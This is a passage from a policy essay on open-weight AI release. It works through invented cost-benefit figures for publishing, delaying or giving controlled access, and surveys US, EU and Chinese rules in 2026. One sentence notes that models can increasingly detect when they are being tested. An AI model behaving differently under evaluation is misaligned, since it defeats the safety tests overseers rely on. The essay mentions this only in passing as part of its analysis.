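Developers can also be open about methods and data while keeping the weights private. Outsiders could then examine the training data and read the developer's safety tests, but not probe the finished model's internals. A criminal gets much less from a training recipe than from a finished model, but a rival with enough chips can use the recipe to catch up. This openness therefore suits someone who worries more about misuse than about a race. The AI Futures Project chose a version of it for Plan A, together with limits on the race.

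Developers could also publish encrypted weights that run only with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues consider this promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on a frontier model.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the considerations combine. One developer has a weak model and another has a model near AGI. Each can publish at once, publish after twelve months, or keep the weights and give thousands of outside researchers supervised access, including to the model's internals. The score is

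research value + reduction in concentration − (added chance of catastrophe × damage)

The damage is 100 points for the weak model and 1,000 for the one near AGI.

| Model and policy | Research value | Reduction in concentration | Added chance of catastrophe | Expected marginal harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, publish now | 10 | 4 | 3% | 3 | **11** |
| Weak, publish after 12 months | 5 | 2 | 1% | 1 | **6** |
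| Weak, controlled access | 4 | 1 | 0% | 0 | **5** |
| Near AGI, publish now | 20 | 30 | 10% | 100 | **−50** |
| Near AGI, publish after 12 months | 12 | 12 | 4% | 40 | **−16** |
| Near AGI, controlled access | 14 | 6 | 0.5% | 5 | **15** |

Controlled access works poorly for the weak model because many small projects would never apply for it. It works better for a model near AGI, because researchers gain more from studying such a model while it is still current.

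Immediate release comes out best for the weak model and controlled access comes out best near AGI, even though every benefit of publishing is larger near AGI. The result depends mostly on the added chance of catastrophe. Immediate release would also come out best near AGI if each of those chances were less than about a third of the figure in the table (3.2% instead of 10% for immediate release), or if reducing concentration were worth more than about 3.7 times as much in every row. No available evidence settles either number, though Jeremy Howard might well accept the second change, since he fears a few people controlling AGI more than he fears misuse.

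Publishing after twelve months ranks second for both models. Near AGI, it would be better than controlled access if defenders used the year to reduce the added chance from 4% to below 0.9%. Such a reduction is easier to imagine for flaws in web browsers than for new diseases.

Withholding a model can still be worthwhile when somebody else is about to publish an equal one, although a common objection is that it is then pointless. Suppose the rival's release reduces the effect of the developer's own choice to a tenth. The marginal harm of publishing near AGI falls from 100 points to 10, but the benefits also fall, from 50 to 5, because researchers can use the rival's model too. Controlled access still ranks first, with 1.5 points, and immediate release ranks last, with −5. The decision matters less, but the ranking would change only if the rival's release removed a larger share of the harm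 than of the benefit.

### What waiting is worth

The table assumes that a developer that delays will publish after twelve months whatever it has learned. It does better if it keeps the choice open. Suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain whether publishing the model near AGI would lead to catastrophe. The developer would then publish in 96% of cases and gain 24 points each time:

0.96 × 24 ≈ 23

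Waiting beats controlled access, at 15 points, and is 39 points better than a fixed commitment to publish. Economists call this gain option value. A developer that publishes at once gets none of it, because it can't withdraw the weights if bad news arrives a month later. If developers could recall weights, most of the advantage of waiting would disappear, because they could publish and then withdraw any models that proved dangerous.

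Real tests make mistakes. If the test never condemns a safe model but misses a share *m* of the dangerous ones, the expected total is

0.96 × 24 + 0.04 × *m* × (24 − 1,000)

This falls below 15 when *m* is more than about 21%, so waiting to decide is better than relying on controlled access alone only if the test catches at least roughly four in five dangerous models. Developers can't assume it will, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

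Delaying a release also adds no value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. NTIA noted that most research on capabilities uses models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after the release. A developer can avoid part of this problem by giving researchers controlled access during the delay, including the right to fine-tune, so that they can produce research and better inform the release decision.

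### Law and policy in late 2026

The United States has no general ban on publishing weights, and the White House's August testing framework left out American open-weight models, at least at first. Export controls can restrict closed models, as the June order against Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the order required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Such an order works only while the developer still controls access to the model.

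Washington has taken narrower steps on Chinese open models. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, support for American competitors and technical defences against distillation. Companies supply some of those defences. In October, for example, Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation records in ways that could help them extract Claude's reasoning.

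The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but developers of the most capable ones, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, still have obligations. Tse and colleagues explain that under the Act's code of practice, these developers should evaluate their models, test their resistance to attack, report serious incidents and protect their systems. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the law. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the code puts more weight on safeguards and documentation before release because nobody can monitor an open model well afterward. A company that changes a model enough to significantly alter its abilities or risks can become legally responsible for it as a provider. This rule covers businesses but does little about an anonymous user who uploads a copy with the safeguards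 removed.

China regulates AI services closely, but its 2023 rules on generative AI deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The national cybersecurity standards committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government had not decided how to balance the two. It could have stopped the release of Kimi K3, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that some analysts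 thought a change in policy might be imminent.

### Where one country's rule fails

A US ban on open release would gain no time at first, because the best model anyone could download would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If China imposed a ban instead, the best would be Amazon's Ergo. On Raschka's December figures, open models' lag behind the closed frontier would then grow from 93 days to 177, a gain of about twelve weeks. Bans in both countries would gain more time, until developers elsewhere caught up.

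Hedlin (2026) concludes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority instead of leaving the field to China. This could help the many businesses that would choose a model with better safeguards, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from choosing one with weaker safeguards.

A shared rule would avoid this problem, but in 2025 the Centre for Future Generations found no international consensus on how to govern open models. A declaration from that year's Paris summit, with 64 signatories, endorsed open-source AI but didn't address the special risks of advanced models. Neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

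National rules can still reach the companies that host large models. NTIA noted that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal orders more effective against them than against small ones. Someone who needs 35 high-end chips to run Kimi K3 will usually have to rent them, and a government can require the chips' owner to check who its customers are. Such rules become harder to enforce as people shrink the models. By 2 September, a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, one set of compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware had more than 74,000 downloads.
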